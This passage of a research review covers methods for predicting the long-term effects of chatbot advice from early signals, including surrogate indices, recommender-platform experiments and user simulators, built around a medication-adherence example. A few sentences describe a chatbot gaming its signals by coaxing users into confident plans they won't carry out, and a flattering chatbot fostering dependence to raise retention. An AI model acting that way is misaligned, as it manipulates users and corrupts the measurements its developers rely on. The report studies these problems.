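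(1/*n*) Σ [*w*(*h*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ) · (*y*ᵢ − *d̂*(*h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)) + *d̂*(*h*ᵢ, π₁)]

Here *d̂* is a fitted prediction of the action effect, and *d̂*(*h*ᵢ, π₁) is its average over the replies and early signals that the new policy would produce. The importance weight *w* now compares how often each early signal, rather than each reply, occurs under the two policies.

In the earlier log of 1,000 conversations, raising the careful answer's share from 20% to 90% would raise the share of users who say they will continue from only 72% to 79%. The weights are therefore 1.10 for those users and 0.75 for the rest, much closer to 1 than the reply weights of 4.5 and 0.125. Setting the action effect to zero gives an estimate of 0.501, far below the true value of 0.707. The true action effect of the careful answer is 35 points among users who say they will continue and 10 points among the others. Using these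 effects in *d̂* gives an estimate of exactly 0.707.

In this example, the developer still has to learn the 35 and the 10 from the same 200 careful conversations that made the ordinary estimate noisy. LOPE helps most when the early signals explain much of the late outcome, because its estimate then depends little on *d̂*. With accurate weights, it is unbiased if either surrogacy holds or *d̂* correctly predicts the difference in late outcome between any two replies among users with the same early signals. Predicting this difference is easier than predicting the outcomes themselves, since an error common to all replies cancels out.

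In synthetic data with a moderate violation of surrogacy, LOPE's average squared error was 36% lower than the doubly robust estimator's with 200 records, and 71% lower than the surrogate method's with 1,000. LOPE's advantage was smaller in the test on the streaming platform. About four million users each got one of three recommendation policies for three weeks, and the researchers used streams, clicks, likes and dislikes from the first week to predict listening in the third. The doubly robust estimator's squared errors were 9% to 15% larger than LOPE's, and the surrogate method's were 11% to 19% larger.

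These results are encouraging for predicting the same behavior two weeks ahead, but predicting a refill three months later from a sentence typed in a chat is a much larger extrapolation. LOPE also chooses among a fixed list of items, so a developer would have to sort the chatbot's replies into categories.

### Updating the forecast as outcomes arrive

The methods so far make one prediction from one set of early signals, but evidence about a late outcome usually accumulates. In the monthly model of the tablet case, a user who gets the careful answer has a 74% chance of being on treatment after three months. If she is on treatment after the first month, the chance rises to 82%, and if she isn't, it falls to 9%. The corresponding figures after the second month are 90% and 5%.

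*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem at Spotify, which wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to 60 days later but has no 60-day data on new shows. The algorithm learns from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. It keeps a probability distribution over each show's long-term appeal and updates it daily with new data on listeners' behavior, which the paper calls *progressive feedback*. To choose a recommendation, it draws one value for each show from these distributions and picks the show with the highest value, a method called *Thompson sampling*. Shows whose appeal is uncertain therefore still get some listeners, and the algorithm can learn from their behavior.

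Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward the algorithm loses by not knowing the best show from the start. The limit is lower when the early data carries more information about the eventual outcome. If the early data carries none, the algorithm does no better than one that waits for that outcome. In an A/B test, progressive feedback improved recommendations, and Spotify now uses the idea in its live system.

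The algorithm treats early listening as an imperfect indicator, so it doesn't require full surrogacy, but it does need new items to develop roughly as old ones did. Suppose a chatbot developer used it to choose among several safe wordings of the careful answer, and one wording did well for two months but led users to quit in the third. The algorithm would favor that wording at first, but would correct the error as the third month's data arrived. A surrogate index based on the first month would continue to overrate it.

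### Advice that continues after the measurement

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that most research on surrogates concerns treatments that end before the late outcome, such as a job-training course. A chatbot, however, may advise the same user for months. Its answers in the second month also affect whether she is on treatment in the third, and a first-week measurement cannot reflect those answers. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) observes that an early measurement can also miss the fatigue that repeated reminders cause.

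Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, replace surrogacy with a weaker condition for such cases. If τ is everything that happens to a user in the early period, they assume that

E[later rewards | τ, new policy] = E[later rewards | τ, old policy]

Strict surrogacy would require this for every possible policy, including one that stops giving advice. The weaker version covers only the old policy and the one under test. For the tablet chatbot, it means two users with the same first two weeks can expect the same later outcomes, whichever of the two versions they continue to use. That is plausible if the new version differs mainly in its first answer, but it fails if the new version also starts sending reminders in the second month.

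The simplest estimator learns from old data to predict the full outcome from the early period, then averages its predictions for users who have tried the new policy briefly. A doubly robust version also corrects the predictions with reweighted errors from the old data. Unlike the estimators in the last section, both can handle kinds of reply that the old chatbot never gave, as long as users' early histories look like some in the old data.

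The researchers tested the estimators on simulated patients with sepsis, where the new policy could use a drug that the old one couldn't. After two of 20 steps, the estimators' errors were 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 for LOPE and 0.02 for following the same number of patients to the end. In simulated HIV treatment, the best estimator had an error of 51 after 20 of 200 steps, compared with 68 for LOPE. The paper calls these figures mean squared errors, but methods that only extrapolated early rewards had errors of 400 to 404, almost the same as the new policy's true value of 405, which suggests that the errors weren't squared. If so, even 51 is large, because the new policy was only 68 better than the old one.

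### Learning at two speeds

A developer may want to train the chatbot on late outcomes as well as predict them, but late outcomes are far too scarce to teach a language model how to write. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) splits the training between two policies. A micro policy learns from plentiful immediate feedback and comes in several versions, which differ in how they balance goals or in a setting such as how varied the wording is. A macro policy uses the late outcomes only to learn which version suits which kind of user.

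The method can greatly reduce the amount of late-outcome data needed because the macro policy has little to learn. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, immediate feedback was enough to learn 49 of them well, and only one had to be corrected using late outcomes, which reduced the late data needed by about 98%. The tablet developer could similarly train versions of the chatbot that put more or less weight on caution, then use three-month outcomes to choose between them for new and long-standing patients. The method can't find a good answer that none of the versions would give. If immediate feedback has made them all permissive, the macro policy can only choose the least permissive one.

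The researchers tested the approach on conversations in which a language model played either a child or an expert. The macro policy chose how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness for each. After five turns, another language model scored satisfaction with the whole conversation. The two-level method scored higher than any fixed balance. Optimizing each reply separately could make the whole conversation worse.

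In this test, "long-term" means five turns of one simulated chat. The final score is immediate feedback, because the simulated user never acts on anything. Rastogi and colleagues also tested three time scales in a simulated recommender, where the longer-term rewards stood for weekly return and subscription renewal. They say public data with real outcomes at several time scales is scarce. The method doesn't model how a reply changes the user's later state, which they leave to future work.

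### Predicting an experiment before it runs

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that predicts the result of an A/B test before any user has seen the new chatbot. Each candidate version answers the same 4,832 stored conversations. A classifier trained on past chats scores each answer by how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then uses the difference in average scores, along with other facts about the versions, to predict the change in engagement over seven days.

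The researchers say this can fail at three layers. First, the label the classifier learns may not represent the outcome that matters. Second, the classifier may not respond properly to the new version's behavior. Third, the stored conversations and the formula may lose differences that would appear among real users. They advise checking the layers in that order because no later adjustment can fix a label that measures the wrong thing.

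They froze the system and tested its predictions on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It predicted a clear gain or loss in 75 of them. In 58 of those, the experiment found a clear effect in the same direction, and in the other 17 the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The experiments also found 10 clear effects that the system hadn't predicted. The classifier's raw score, by contrast, got the direction wrong 31 times.

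Much of that improvement came from accounting for whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. The raw score had consistently ranked models from different tiers in the wrong order, and the formula reversed that order. A developer comparing two wordings of advice would normally be comparing versions within one tier. For those comparisons, the full system scored 66.7% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed effects and false alarms, and the raw score got 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

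The system's target is engagement, which Li and colleagues warn isn't a measure of users' welfare. A return within six hours is as ambiguous as any other return visit. Under the researchers' own ordering, this fault is in the first layer, so better calibration wouldn't make the system measure benefit.

The design could work with a better label, such as whether the user is still on treatment. But Meta had results from 27 experiments, most of which took a week of data collection, and Netflix has checked surrogates against 200 past A/B tests. An advice developer would need a similar collection of trials with outcomes measured after three months, and running even eight of those one after another would take two years.

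### Signals that suit advice

Until such trials exist, a developer has to choose early signals by reasoning about how the advice works. Athey and colleagues recommend using several, because each can capture a route to the outcome that the others miss. In their example, an advertiser predicts purchases from clicks. Clicks predict purchases well when advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. Similarly, a chatbot that coaxes users into saying "yes, I'll continue" would make that answer a less reliable predictor of whether they do.

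For advice, three signals can help a developer judge whether the user understood it, what she intends to do and what she has done. In a *teach-back*, she explains in her own words what she should do about her tablets and why. Her answer can reveal that she took "ask about switching" to mean "stop and then ask". The developer can also ask her what she will do and when. "I'll phone the surgery on Thursday" is more informative than a yes, and the developer can later check whether she did. After a week, the developer can send a follow-up message asking whether she has phoned, is taking the tablets and has ordered the next packet.

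The follow-up should be the most useful of the three in the tablet case because it comes closest to the step where the permissive answer causes harm. Suppose that a week after the chat, 45% of the permissive group and 80% of the careful group have ordered a refill or contacted their prescriber. If 85% of the people who do so and 10% of the rest are on treatment at three months, the index predicts that 44% of the permissive group and 70% of the careful group will be on treatment then. The true figures are 41% and 74%, so this index captures 26 points of the 33-point difference between the groups, compared with 6 for the question about intentions.

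The message is also a reminder, so it may change the behavior it measures. The old data must therefore come from people who got the same message. Users who have stopped taking their tablets may be less likely to reply. A chatbot trained to increase these signals could also learn to get users to state confident plans that they won't carry out. The developer can detect this by following a random sample of users for the full three months and checking, separately for each answer, how many of those who reported a refill are still on treatment.

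## What recommender platforms learned from long experiments

Companies that recommend videos, music, posts and search results already have collections of trials with late outcomes, which an advice developer would need years to build. They have run controlled experiments for well over a decade and kept some going for months or years. They usually care about *retention*, meaning whether people keep using the product. Retention is a questionable measure of good advice, but the experiments show how an effect on people can change between the first week and the second year.

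*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a one-day workshop. The standard problem it describes is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. The paper notes that a change to a chatbot's model or instructions may pose a similar problem. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, most for two weeks or less, so they make nearly all their decisions from early data.

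### Most effects keep their direction

The experts agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The size of an effect changes more often. In a test at Pinterest, badges raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily use.

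If effects rarely change sign, the best early signal may be an early measurement of the target itself. Sigerson and colleagues call this an *autosurrogate* and say that it is often hard to beat. In the tablet case, the autosurrogate for treatment after three months is treatment after one month. The careful answer is ahead by 18 points at one month and 33 points at three, so the early gap favors the right answer but understates its advantage by almost half. A developer could correct for this by multiplying the early gap by a factor estimated from past trials.

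The evidence that reversals are rare is weaker than the experts' agreement suggests. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are large, especially when they are bad, so the long experiments they can look back on are not typical. Published cases may overstate how common reversals are, since a reversal makes a more interesting paper. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The experts also mostly judged early signals by whether they led to the same decision as the late outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

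### Netflix's test of two-week predictions

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested an autosurrogate on 1,098 arms from 200 Netflix A/B tests of personalization algorithms. For each arm, they measured the effect on a daily outcome averaged over 63 days, then tried to predict that effect from the first 14 days. The prediction for each user was a weighted sum of the 14 daily values. They learned the weights either from the same users' behavior before the test or from a similar test, and the two methods gave closely matching results.

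If Netflix launched every change with a positive and statistically significant effect, the 14-day prediction and the 63-day measurement would lead to the same decision about 95% of the time. The prediction picked out 65% of the arms that Netflix would have launched after 63 days (recall), and 79% of the arms it picked also passed the 63-day test (precision). The paper's abstract lists both figures as recall, but the main text identifies the 79% as precision.

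Working back from these rounded percentages gives roughly the following results for every 1,000 arms:

| | Launch on 63-day result | Don't launch on 63-day result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on 14-day prediction | 62 | 17 |
| Don't launch on 14-day prediction | 34 | 887 |

Most changes make no detectable improvement, so a company that launched nothing would agree with the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. The prediction's 95% agreement is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Recall is more informative because it shows that the prediction misses about a third of the improvements. But recall doesn't account for the 17 mistaken launches, and it counts large and tiny missed improvements equally. Calculating it also means taking the 63-day result as the truth, although that result contains random error and includes the 14 days used to make the prediction.

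The mistakes were fairly harmless, since the prediction never favored an arm that was significantly worse than the control after 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to match the gains from two-month tests, but the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many tests. They conclude that faster testing is probably worth the lost accuracy. They assume that additional tests require few resources and that good ideas don't run out.

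The test covers only one kind of product change and stops at day 63. It therefore can't detect effects that reverse after several months.

### Changes to content quality

The workshop identified reversals as more common in content quality, some pricing experiments, and games that charge players so aggressively that they leave. The content quality cases are the most relevant to advice.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
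|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality signals from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity down after two years |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Bing shows worse search results | Sessions per user up for three days | Sessions per user down after about two weeks |

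*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an account of an earlier industry workshop, reports the first and third cases. Platforms rank mainly by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Most also use *quality signals*, which score an item regardless of who sees it. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer of these signals. The signals against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the biggest difference. Without them, people were more active at first but less active two years later. A likely explanation is that people click on clickbait, are disappointed, and gradually learn to expect this.

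These examples are striking but thinly documented. The one-month Facebook figure comes from an internal document, the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and the YouTube figures from an executive's account in another book. Neither workshop report gives the size of the drop in activity in the Facebook group. Sending fewer notifications also doesn't always reduce engagement at first. Meta (2022) describes how its Instagram app began choosing notifications by how much each would change a person's behavior instead of how likely the person was to click. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and found no decline in engagement.

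The Bing experiment is much better documented. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, split 2.2 million users into two groups for 47 days in 2011 and gave one group an older, worse ranking algorithm. That group started more sessions than the other in the first three days, but the difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, when the group was starting fewer. The early rise could therefore have been chance, so the experiment doesn't contradict Microsoft's finding that its records contain no significant reversals.

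Other metrics showed the problem on the first day. Users with the worse ranking needed 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group. The share of successful searches, in which a user clicked a result and stayed on the page for over 30 seconds, also fell. A metric close to the user's task thus detected the problem sooner than one that counted visits. Song and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether each frequent user's weekly sessions would rise or fall. A model using only past session counts did little better than guessing, but one that included clicks and failed searches was right 72% of the time.

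Few people gave up on the search engine. Users in both groups remained active over a span of about 11 days on average, and the worse ranking reduced the number of days with a search only from 4.515 to 4.500. The effect was larger among people who began to encounter badly degraded results after the third week. Their daily sessions fell by up to 20% compared with similar users in the control group. They also shifted toward easier tasks, with the share of their searches that looked for a known website rising from about 40% to as much as 64%.

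Chatbot users could react the same way. Someone who gets bad advice about her medication might stop asking about her health but keep asking for recipes. The developer would then learn almost nothing about the advice from her return visits.

### Measuring how users have changed

The result of a long experiment can combine a change in users with the direct effect of what they are shown. If a search company shows one group more advertisements for three months, that group's clicks will differ partly because the page has more advertisements and partly because people have learned to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google separates these effects.

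The first is a *post-period*, in which Google shows both groups the same advertisements after the three months end. Any remaining difference in clicks must then come from what the groups experienced earlier. But Google gets no result until the treatment ends.

The second method gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google picks a new random group from people who usually see the normal number of advertisements and shows them the higher number for that day only. It compares them with the group that has seen the higher number since the experiment began. Both groups see the same number of advertisements that day but have different histories, so the difference in their clicks shows how much the long-term group has changed so far.

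Google found that people's willingness to click on ads depends on the quality of the ads they have seen or clicked before. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures this quality by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. The effects on phones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. Short tests could have favored showing more ads, because revenue rises before people learn to ignore them.

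Both designs would work for a chatbot. A developer could assign people to a flattering or a neutral version for three months, then give everyone the neutral version and ask both groups the same questions about a new problem. If the group that had used the flattering version were more inclined to act without consulting anyone else, the earlier conversations would have changed the users themselves. Comparing the groups while both versions are running can't show this, because the users would still be reacting to different replies.

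Some changes in users take much longer than three months. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The listeners were about three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month experiment would have suggested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on listening took over a year to stabilize but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. Developers of AI advice also can't assume that one experiment length will suit every outcome. Users might settle into a pattern of refilling prescriptions long before their reliance on the chatbot stabilizes.

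### Learning which early signals to trust

Goli and colleagues also used the Pandora experiment to test methods that don't use randomization. They compared the long-term effects of advertising measured in the experiment with estimates from standard observational methods, including detailed controls for differences between listeners, comparisons of the same listeners over time, and instrumental variables. According to Sigerson and colleagues' summary, the observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

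The experts expect similar confounding in surrogate indices based on ordinary usage data. For example, people with more free time use a product more both this week and six months from now. Two organizations nevertheless reported that their observational indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcomes. A biased index can still rank product changes well, but the organizations had too few long experiments to be sure they would detect its failures.

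Past experiments are a better source, although they can mislead too. Suppose a developer has run many small trials of different wordings and compares each trial's effect on refills after a week with its effect on treatment after three months. In some trials, the group with the new wording will by chance include more of the conscientious users, and it will do better on both measures even if the wording makes no difference. Across many trials, these chance differences make early and late effects look strongly related even when the true effects are unrelated.

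The developer can remove this bias by randomly splitting the users in each trial into two halves, then estimating the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, so that chance errors in the two estimates are no longer correlated. But the developer still needs at least as many long trials as early signals in the index. The trials also have to resemble the change under test, because an index learned from notification experiments may fail for changes in ranking.

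Pinterest's attempt to optimize for retention shows that a seemingly sensible signal can be misleading. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior that precedes a lasting rise in activity among people who seldom use the site. Clicking on posts was positively associated with such a rise, but the association became negative once the researchers adjusted for how many posts each person had seen. The association with saving posts remained positive.

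They also added a penalty for posts that people open and abandon within a second. The main feed's overall metrics improved, but over a longer period, retention worsened among less active users. Lowering the threshold to half a second for these users solved the problem in a month-long test. Averages could hide a similar failure in advice. For example, a shorter answer might help people who already understand their treatment but leave others confused.

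Sometimes a developer has both an early signal and a small amount of data on the real outcome. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), Chou, a researcher at Netflix, proposes combining them as

decision score = *a* · (effect on the early signal) + (1 − *a*) · (effect on the real outcome)

The weight *a* should be high when past experiments show that the early signal is reliable, and should fall as the experiment grows and measures the real outcome more precisely. With the values in Chou's first simulation, the formula gives the early signal about 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users and about 11% when each has 20,000. This matters at Netflix because most product changes affect retention too little for an everyday experiment to detect. The tablet developer could rely mainly on the one-week follow-up message at first, then give more weight to actual treatment as the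 three-month results came in.

### Spotify's sixty-day podcast recommendations

Spotify went beyond predicting a long-term outcome and used it to choose recommendations. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system that scores each podcast the user hasn't tried as

score = chance that the user tries it × (1 + expected number of later days with it)

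The second factor covers roughly the next 60 days. If a user has a 10% chance of trying a show and would then return to it on two days, the show scores 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. A show with a 6% chance and nine expected return days scores 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.6. The old system considered only the first factor, the chance of trying a show, so it would recommend the first show.

A single recommendation has a tiny effect on someone's total listening over two months, and ordinary variation would hide it. It is easier to learn whether people return to a particular show, and Spotify can use data from everyone who discovered that show, including through search. In illustrative tests, this approach needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic method.

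In the first experiment, Spotify showed each user one recommendation and tracked their listening for 60 days. For 63% of users, the policies tested did not all choose the same show. Among these users, the long-term system led fewer people to try the recommended show, but total listening to it over the 60 days was 81% higher. In a second experiment, the system ranked a row of recommendations for nine weeks. By the eighth week, users who received its rankings were listening to 1.7% more podcast minutes overall. This increase is smaller because it counts all podcast listening, most of which is unrelated to that row.

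The method assumes that people who try a show because of a recommendation will return as often as similar people who find it themselves. Spotify could check this assumption in its own logs, and the predictions matched the results almost perfectly. The method also assumes that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to others. That is probably false, but the rise in overall listening suggests that the new shows were not just replacing old ones.

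An advice developer could use a similar formula, multiplying the chance that a user takes a step by how much the step helps her. The permissive answer about the tablets would score badly, because users would be likely to follow it and it would harm them. For the careful answer, the developer could use clinic records to estimate the benefit of contacting a prescriber. But patients who phone on their own initiative are probably more motivated than those who phone because a chatbot suggested it. The developer would need health records to check whether both groups benefit equally.

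### Whether retention shows that users benefit

Platforms have a reasonable case for counting retention, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the "active choice to use the platform". A misleading headline can get someone to click, but a person who still returns after six months has had many chances to leave. The long experiments partly support this view. Clickbait eventually reduced activity, worse search results reduced visits, and better advertisements made people more willing to click. Many experts at the earlier workshop believed that improving content quality often raises long-term retention, so a company that waits long enough may have a commercial reason to serve its users better.

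People's use of a platform can change a lot without a measurable change in how well they are doing. In 2020, feeds in roughly chronological order reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Large ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with a major new ranking system and users who had gone without it for six months.

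These results mean that a company can't infer a gain in well-being from a gain in use. They don't establish that higher retention harms people. Broad questionnaires may be too insensitive to detect an effect, and experiments on individuals miss effects that spread through society, as Cunningham and colleagues caution.

There is more direct evidence of a conflict for chatbots. In studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering chatbot lowered users' satisfaction with their social lives, yet it was the version most people wanted to keep. A chatbot could also increase retention by making people more dependent on it or by changing what they want.

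The platforms' argument depends on users noticing when a product has served them badly. A searcher soon sees that a page is irrelevant, and someone who follows bad cooking advice finds out when they eat the meal. Retention may eventually reflect the quality of that kind of advice. But a missed blood-pressure tablet usually causes no symptoms and doesn't appear in the chatbot's logs. Running the experiment for two years doesn't help if the user never connects her condition with the chatbot's answer.

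Retention would be a weak signal even if every user who suffered serious harm left. In the invented case, the permissive answer causes about 1.5 additional strokes or heart attacks per 1,000 users in the first year. If all those people stopped using the chatbot, retention would fall by 0.15 percentage points. But if the permissive answer also persuaded two more users per 1,000 to stay because it was friendlier, retention would rise overall. Detecting a drop of 0.15 points would also take around 1.7 million users for each answer, if about half of all users normally stay for a year.

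### Asking users and following them outside the product

Platforms already supplement engagement data with information that people give deliberately. Some ask a random sample of users about a particular item, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Random sampling matters because people who volunteer feedback are not typical users. In a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking political content partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12%. The predictions can be rough, however, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

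The experts found that narrow questions work better than broad ones, because ranking changes often affect whether people report a specific experience, such as seeing nudity, but seldom affect their overall satisfaction enough to measure. An advice developer should therefore ask whether a user contacted her prescriber, rather than whether the chatbot improved her life. The developer should also send the follow-up question by default, with a way to decline, because few people change their settings. When Instagram let users choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

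Companies can also use long experiments to study outcomes other than retention. Platforms such as Facebook keep *holdout groups*, random sets of users who don't get new features, to measure the combined effect of many changes. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) uses a long-running holdout group at Facebook to study how ads affect users' welfare. The tablet developer could keep a random group on an earlier safe version of the chatbot for a year and, with users' permission, compare pharmacy refills between that group and everyone else. The comparison should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, whom a short experiment on active users would tend to miss.

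## Building and testing models of the user

A *user model*, which researchers also call a world model of the user, predicts how a user's state and behavior change in response to what the AI says. A developer needs one to predict the effect of an answer before anyone reads it, because long experiments and holdout groups only measure the effects of advice people have already received. A *user simulator* is a user model that a developer runs to produce replies, actions or ratings in place of a real person.

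The monthly tablet model is a very small user model. It can make predictions about an answer only if the developer already knows that answer's stopping probability. Richer models are meant to cover answers that nobody has tested.

### What goes into a user model

The oldest approach is to write the user model's rules by hand. RecSim, a platform that Google researchers released in 2019, lets developers specify a simulated user's state, how each recommended item changes it and how the user chooses. In one of its sample environments, "chocolate" items attract more engagement than "kale" items but gradually lower the user's satisfaction. Developers can use such a simulation to test whether a learning algorithm finds a delayed effect they have written into the rules, but not whether real users respond that way.

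Other models learn from data how a hidden state changes. The newest approach has a language model play the user.

| Type of model | State | Prediction | Data | What a developer can ask it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | A few variables chosen by the designer | Next state and action | Little or none | What follows if the assumptions are right |
| Learned hidden state | Estimated beliefs, motivation or similar | Next state and what the user says or does | Records of users over time, often with labels | How a known kind of reply changes the user |
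| Language model playing a user | A written profile and the conversation so far | Next message, action or rating | General text, sometimes real conversations | How a user would react to any wording |

Many systems combine these. Unlike the monthly model, a language model can accept any reply as input, but it will produce a plausible reaction even when it has no basis for one.

### A user who always obeys

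Suppose the tablet developer tests answers on simulated users who do exactly what the chatbot suggests. After three months, 100% of users given the careful answer are on treatment, compared with 0% of those given the permissive one. The simulation ranks the two answers correctly, but its gap of 100 points is three times the true gap of 33.

The developer then tries a blunt third answer, "Keep taking them." Only 55% of real users follow it, because it does nothing about their side effects, whereas 74% stay on treatment after the careful answer. The simulated users comply without needing a reason, so the blunt answer also scores 100% in the simulation. The simulator therefore misses a 19-point difference between two answers that recommend much the same thing, which is the kind of difference a developer would most want to know about.

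Actual simulators are less extreme but tend to err in this direction. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), counselors who practiced on patients simulated by a language model found them realistic in many ways, but too motivated and ready for change. The counselors wanted the patients to show more resistance and ambivalence.

### Separating what changes from what the user says

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, a system that estimates a user's hidden state and plans its replies around it. In the paper's example, a user says she has been taking a new medication for two weeks. She may be worried about side effects, pleased with her progress or thinking of stopping, and each state calls for a different reply.

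PUMA's user model has two parts:

*p*(*o*_*t*, *s*_*t* | *s*_*t*−1, *a*_*t*−1) = *p*(*s*_*t* | *s*_*t*−1, *a*_*t*−1) · *p*(*o*_*t* | *s*_*t*)

The transition model, the first factor on the right, predicts how the chatbot's last reply *a* changes the user's state *s*. The observation model, the second factor, predicts what a user in that state will say, *o*.

In the tablet case, the transition model gives a 10% chance that a user has stopped one month after the careful answer. She then writes that she has been feeling much better. Suppose 60% of users who have stopped would write this, and 30% of those who haven't. The chance that she has stopped rises to 0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30), or 18%. PUMA states this update as a minimization over possible beliefs *q*:

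KL(*q*(*s*) ‖ predicted *s*) − E_*q*[log *p*(*o* | *s*)]

The KL divergence measures how far the new belief departs from the transition model's prediction. The other term favors states that make what she said likely. If *q* can be any distribution, minimizing gives the ordinary Bayesian answer, 18% in this case.

PUMA chooses the reply with the lowest sum of two quantities. The first is the uncertainty about the user's state that would remain after her next message. The second is low when that message is likely to be one the designers want. When PUMA is unsure about the user, this rule favors asking her a question.

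Both quantities have a weakness when used to score advice. The preference applies to her next message, so "I'll keep taking them" counts as success even if she doesn't. The derivation also drops a term for how uncertain her state would be before she replies, on the grounds that it hardly varies between actions. Without that term, advice that pushes every user into the same predictable state also scores well, although it reveals nothing about her.

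In practice, language models carry out these steps by following written prompts. To choose an action, the model is prompted to consider what the counselor still needs to learn and what would move the patient toward change.

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. In one dataset of annotated sessions, it predicted the client's next stage of readiness correctly 71.7% of the time. In a second dataset, with 133 real transcripts, it predicted whether the client's next words would favor change, oppose it or do neither. It was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a model four times its size that was just given the conversation.

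Transcripts can't show how a client would have responded to a different counselor, so the researchers also built a simulator called DynPatient. A language model writes the client's words, but explicit rules control the client's progress. The simulator checks whether the counselor's words are close in meaning to sentences in the client's profile about beliefs, motives and acceptable plans. Once the counselor has touched on 30% of these sentences, the client begins to recognize the problem. After that, a readiness score has to cross a threshold before the client is prepared to act. Each new topic raises the score, and returning to an old one raises it less each time.

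With PUMA as the counselor, 75.9% of simulated clients became prepared to act, compared with 52% for the best alternative using the same language model. This result partly reflects a match between the two designs, because DynPatient's rules reward a counselor for finding new concerns and PUMA's planning encourages this. A language-model judge rated PUMA's counseling 4.37 out of 5 and that of the human counselors in the data 3.85, which is a reason to doubt the judge. Luo and colleagues use the simulator only to compare counseling methods and don't treat its results as evidence of clinical effectiveness.

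### Tracking beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions

*COGNITIVE WORLD MODEL for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the user's state into beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. The tablet user might believe that stopping is harmless, want relief from side effects, intend to stop on Monday and feel worried. A good answer could correct the belief but leave the intention unchanged. A model that tracks the four parts separately could represent that outcome, while a single readiness score can't show why the advice failed.

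The CogWM model receives a user profile, the task, the conversation so far and the user's previous state. It predicts the new state and the user's next words together. The training data covers 150,454 user turns from everyday chat, emotional support, appeals for charity donations and recommendations. These conversations had no mental-state labels, so an annotation process summarized each conversation and then assigned states to individual turns. When people checked the labels for beliefs, desires and intentions, precision was 0.77 and recall was 0.79.

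On 7,563 test turns, CogWM predicted the labeled emotion 77.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for GPT-5.5 without CogWM's training. The same process produced the training and test labels, so some of CogWM's lead may come from learning how that process assigns them. Its results for intention were much weaker. It scored 0.458 for similarity to the labeled intention, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.442. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.554 for what appears to be the same model on the same test. Only 8.6% of turns had an intention label. This is a serious limitation for modeling advice, because intention is the part of the state closest to action.

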